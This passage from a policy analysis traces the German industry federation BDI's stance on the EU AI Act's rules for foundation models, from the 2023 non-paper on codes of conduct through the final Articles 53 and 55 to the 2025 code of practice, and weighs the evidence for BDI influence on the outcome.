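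Lawmakers did not accept that the two kinds of law generally duplicate each other. They wrote in recital 37 that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, and that companies can include the extra checks in their existing procedures. But they conceded that overlaps were possible for machinery and moved it from Section A to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes this as a move to a sector-specific approach that exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations.

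Machine builders will still face requirements for AI, which the Commission has to add to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the rules for AI in other products. The maintenance assistant from the earlier example can still count as high-risk under the AI Act if it decides whether a stopped machine may restart, but the detailed requirements for its maker will be in machinery law.

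Medical devices, lifts and toys remain in Section A. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the AI Act's requirements for these products because product law already gives equal or better protection. The organisations behind the open letter had warned that Parliament's proposed changes to Annex I would weaken protection in medical AI. The adopted text bars the Commission from lowering the overall level of protection but lets it judge which product rules are equivalent.

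The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act over-regulates, called the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that the EU had mainly given itself more time. That is fair for most Annex III systems, whose providers will have to meet much the same requirements 16 months later. It is less fair for machine builders, who will have to follow one body of law instead of two. As of December 2026, the main high-risk requirements do not yet apply to anyone, and how much work the change saves machine builders depends on what the Commission writes into the Machinery Regulation.

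## Support for self-regulation and the result in December 2023

The BDI's last known action on foundation models in 2023 came a week after the talks broke down. On 17 November, Table.Media reported that the BDI and its French counterpart, MEDEF, had written to the AI Act's negotiators to oppose the two-tier regulation of foundation models and general-purpose AI. According to the headline, industry was calling for a "new approach". The next day, the German, French and Italian governments circulated a plan to replace the tiers with codes of conduct. The known evidence shows that the BDI shared the governments' objection to the tiers, but not that it supported their plan.

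### What the three governments proposed

In their non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was that every developer of a foundation model would have to make available a model card explaining how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The card's contents would follow developers' own best practice and could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming.

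The codes could follow principles the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process on AI. It is unclear whether developers would have had to sign up to a code. A Reuters report, carried by Euronews as *EU AI Act*, described the commitments as voluntary but binding on companies that joined.

An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies could report breaches to it, and it would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. The governments might add them after an observation period of unspecified length, but only if developers had repeatedly breached the transparency requirements without correcting the breaches, and only after an impact assessment.

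Jascha Bareis, writing in Verfassungsblog, asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody could enforce it. He expected the codes to contain lofty principles with no outside check. He also argued that the plan would shift compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to the thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that use their models. An opinion piece in Le Monde (2023) criticised the three governments' position and warned that foundation models could bring a wave of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents.

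Bareis overstated the lack of outside checks, since the governance body could have examined the model cards. But he was right that the codes would have been weakly enforced. A developer that ignored them would have risked bad publicity and perhaps, some years later, a fine. Even then, the sanctions would have covered only transparency, so a developer could have published an honest model card for an unsafe model without risking a penalty. The governments had promised that the codes would also protect models against abuse.

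The governments replied that it was too early to write "un-tested norms" into law. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Germany's economy ministry, told Reuters that the plan balanced the opportunities and risks of AI in a field that was not yet defined technologically or legally. The governments also wanted the same rules for small and large developers, because customers might trust European start-ups less if they had to meet lower standards.

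The uncertainty was real, and it was a good reason to leave technical details to a code. It was a weaker reason to have no legal duties, because a law can require developers to test their models and leave the testing methods to a code.

### Who endorsed the plan

Bitkom openly supported the non-paper. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, said in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a press statement of 23 November, that the tiered approach was a mistake because a model's size is not a measure of its risk. He also wanted lawmakers to put thoroughness before speed, whereas eight days earlier the DIHK had called for a quick agreement.

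On the same day, DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital industry at EU level, published a joint statement, *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). The signatories supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules on foundation models to transparency. They included Bitkom and ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical industry, but not the BDI. Bitkom and ZVEI belong to the BDI but do not speak for it. The signatories were mostly digital and technology associations, so the BDI's absence does not show that it disagreed.

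Other business groups opposed the tiers but wanted firm duties to share information. The European Round Table for Industry, a group of 60 chief executives and chairs of large companies, wrote to a vice-president of the Commission on 24 November. In the letter, *Regulation of Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2023), it argued that the law should require developers to tell customers about a model's data, parameters and evaluation tests. The BDI had asked only for "limited information obligations".

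The German AI Association agreed with the three governments about the tiers, but in its statement of 30 November, *Current debate about Foundation Model regulation in the EU AI Act* (2023), it called for a clear list of minimum duties for developers. Many of its members build on other companies' models, and it feared that without good documentation they would face legal risks they could not manage. It added that the richest developers might profit from this by offering to cover their customers' liability, which smaller developers could not afford.

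Another joint letter from that period, *Europe needs proportionate regulation to be a leader in AI research*, is on the website of the Portuguese business confederation CIP. Its text does not name the signatories, so there is no basis for attributing it to the BDI.

No known BDI statement endorses the non-paper or its codes of conduct. The BDI did not mention such codes or self-regulation in its September paper, and the press reported on its letter with MEDEF before the governments circulated their plan. The BDI may well have preferred codes without sanctions to legal duties backed by sanctions, but that is a guess based on its other demands.

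### The deal on general-purpose models

Parliament and the Council provisionally settled the rules on foundation models on 7 December, after a first session of 22 hours. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, the result was close to a Commission proposal that combined the Spanish presidency's tiers with the three governments' codes. The negotiators agreed on the whole Act on the evening of 8 December.

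Under Article 53 of the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has to:

- document the model and how it was trained and tested, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it and meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

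Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

A model poses a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level that very few models had reached in late 2023. Under Article 55, providers of such models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattacks, and evaluate them, including with adversarial tests.

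In the German parliament's digital committee on 13 December, Parsa Marvi, a Social Democrat, objected to the threshold on the grounds that developers were moving towards smaller models. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), Brantner answered that other criteria, such as the number of users, might also count. Freshfields explained that the Commission can also change the threshold.

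The Act provides for codes of practice, but their purpose differs from that of the codes in the non-paper. A provider can follow a code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties. A provider that does not follow one still has those duties and must show compliance in another way. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

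| | BDI in 2023 | Non-paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for customers | Limited duties | A model card for every foundation model | Documentation for companies that build on the model |
| Finding and reducing risks | No duty, or only for known risks | Left to codes of conduct | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Summary of training content | Opposed | Not mentioned | Required for all models |
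| Stricter tier | Opposed in the November letter | Opposed | Adopted |
| Sanctions | No specific proposal for model developers | None at first | Fines |

For most models, the BDI got much of what it had asked for in September. Developers of models below the threshold do not have to look for and reduce risks, assess their models' effects on democracy or build in safeguards against illegal output. They have to document energy use but not limit it. Lawmakers could drop these parts of Article 28b for ordinary models partly because they kept the strictest duties for the most capable ones. The BDI and MEDEF had opposed this arrangement in November, although it helped the BDI get these exemptions.

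The BDI lost most clearly on copyright, because the rules require a summary of training content for even the smallest general-purpose models. It also failed to exempt developers of the most capable models from risk assessment, which must cover risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

### How Berlin and industry reacted

Brantner told the committee that the rules on foundation models were very close to what Germany had proposed. She said that the government had never wanted to keep these models out of the law, only to let smaller developers meet their obligations through codes of practice. Her account fits the deal better than the three governments' non-paper, which had proposed codes for all foundation models and rejected the tiers outright. Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) had reported three days earlier that the hardest points had not turned out as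 the German government would have liked.

Brantner was right that codes had survived in some form, but the deal combined them with legal duties, two tiers and fines. Thomas Jarzombek, a Christian Democrat on the committee, complained that the deal stifled foundation models with bureaucracy. On 30 January 2024 the digital minister, Volker Wissing, called the deal an "acceptable compromise" and announced that Germany would support it, Agence Europe reported.

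German business was divided over the deal. Bitkom (2023) called it a "political showcase success at the expense of the economy and society" and said it went too far on generative AI. The German AI Association welcomed it in *EU AI Act* (2023) as a step towards legal certainty. BusinessEurope (2023), to which the BDI belongs, called it a positive step but complained that lawmakers had rushed it and left many questions open.

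There is no known BDI statement on the deal itself. A year later, the BDI's paper on the EU's planned AI liability directive, *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie* (2024), described the Act as an extensive new package of rules with far-reaching effects on safety in the development of AI models.

### The 2025 code of practice and enforcement

The BDI's clearest known statement about codes for model developers is *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a criticism of the third draft of the Act's first code of practice. The BDI published it on 31 March 2025, saying that the draft imposed costly reporting burdens, "especially for industrial use of AI", threatened investment and gave companies too little guidance on complying with the Act.

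The BDI's objection to a draft of the later code makes it harder to describe the BDI as a supporter of codes in general. It does not prove that the BDI would have disliked the voluntary codes of 2023, because the objection was to a particular draft and the later code helps companies meet legal duties. The complaint about industrial users also needs some qualification, because the code is for companies that provide general-purpose models. A machine builder that only buys access to such a model has nothing to sign, though it may pay part of its supplier's costs.

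Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act thought the same draft was too weak. They protested that assessing and reducing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. On democracy, that brought the draft closer to the BDI's 2023 view that governments, not companies, should evaluate such risks, but there is no evidence that the BDI was responsible for the change.

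The final code came out in July 2025. Providers that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that show compliance in other ways, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The legal duties for new models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission's enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, restrict models or withdraw them from the market, and impose fines. The year without fines somewhat resembles the non-paper's observation period, but the Act fixed its end date in advance. Under the non-paper, sanctions would have required repeated breaches, an impact assessment and a new political decision.

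### The evidence on influence

The BDI–MEDEF letter is unlikely to have caused the governments' change of course unless the two federations sent it well before Table.Media reported it. The governments had objected by 10 November at the latest, a week before that report. The letter may still have encouraged them to hold out.

The BDI's July and September papers came early enough to have influenced the result, but other groups made the same case that autumn. In October, the French and German digital associations, Numeum and Bitkom (2023), wrote that it was "far too early" for specific rules on foundation models. A coalition of 15 associations led by the technology lobby group CCIA Europe also wanted any rules to cover high-risk applications rather than the underlying technology.

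The opposition may have started in France. On 10 November, the news site Euractiv reported that Germany and Italy had backed France's opposition, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*. If so, a German association is unlikely to have started it, although it could have helped persuade the German government to join.

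Bareis and Taylor Wessing both give the usual explanation, which is pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was working for Mistral, warned that the Act could kill the company, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said the outcome could be "existential for us". The tiers would probably have exempted both companies from the heaviest duties, but only until their models caught up with the most capable ones.

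Eulerpool's *Critical Two Weeks* reports that SAP, Siemens and the Social Democrats' Business Forum also lobbied, in a joint letter to the chancellery and the economy and digital ministries. It presents the non-paper as a response to industry's concerns, but Eulerpool is a financial data site and offers no evidence for that link. Still, the letter went to the offices that decided Germany's position, whereas the BDI and MEDEF wrote to the Act's negotiators.

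The idea of a code seems to have come at least partly from the German government. Wissing told the Bundestag committee that he had proposed a code of conduct for AI developers at the G7 digital ministers' meeting, partly to prepare for the AI Act talks. The three governments then cited the G7 principles in their non-paper.

The non-paper's wording does not suggest that the BDI influenced it either. The BDI's September paper and the non-paper both argue that risk lies in the use of AI, and both call for information to reach companies further down the supply chain. But the BDI had not proposed model cards, a governance body or delayed sanctions, and the governments did not adopt its more distinctive demands, such as deleting the copyright summary or limiting developers' duties to risks they already know about.

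The European Round Table for Industry's letter repeats the BDI's call for a "thriving European AI ecosystem that can hold its own on the global stage". The next sentence in each text, about balancing EU values against overregulation, is nearly the same. Either the Round Table borrowed from the BDI or both drew on a common source. This is good evidence that business groups shared text, but not that any government used it.

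The BDI's forum with MEDEF and Confindustria met in Berlin on 28 and 29 September, six weeks before the breakdown, and discussed the digital transition among other subjects. But the priorities in MEDEF's summary (2023) are economic security, industrial policy and less bureaucracy, with no mention of foundation models.

Lobbying records do not settle the matter. The BDI's entry on the AI Act in the German lobby register, *Nationale Durchführung von AI-Act und Data Act* (2024), concerns how Germany should implement the law. The BDI filed it in December 2024, a year after the deal. Organisations have had to list individual legislative projects only since March 2024, so the lack of an entry for the 2023 negotiations is weak evidence that the BDI did not lobby on them.

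Azar Haziyev's master's thesis, *Negotiating the EU AI Act* (2025), attributes France's position to its centralised state and its wish for European AI champions, and Germany's to its coordinated market economy, federal structure and concern for legal clarity. This broader explanation leaves room for business associations to influence policy, but no known study or lobbying record traces a clause of the AI Act to the BDI.
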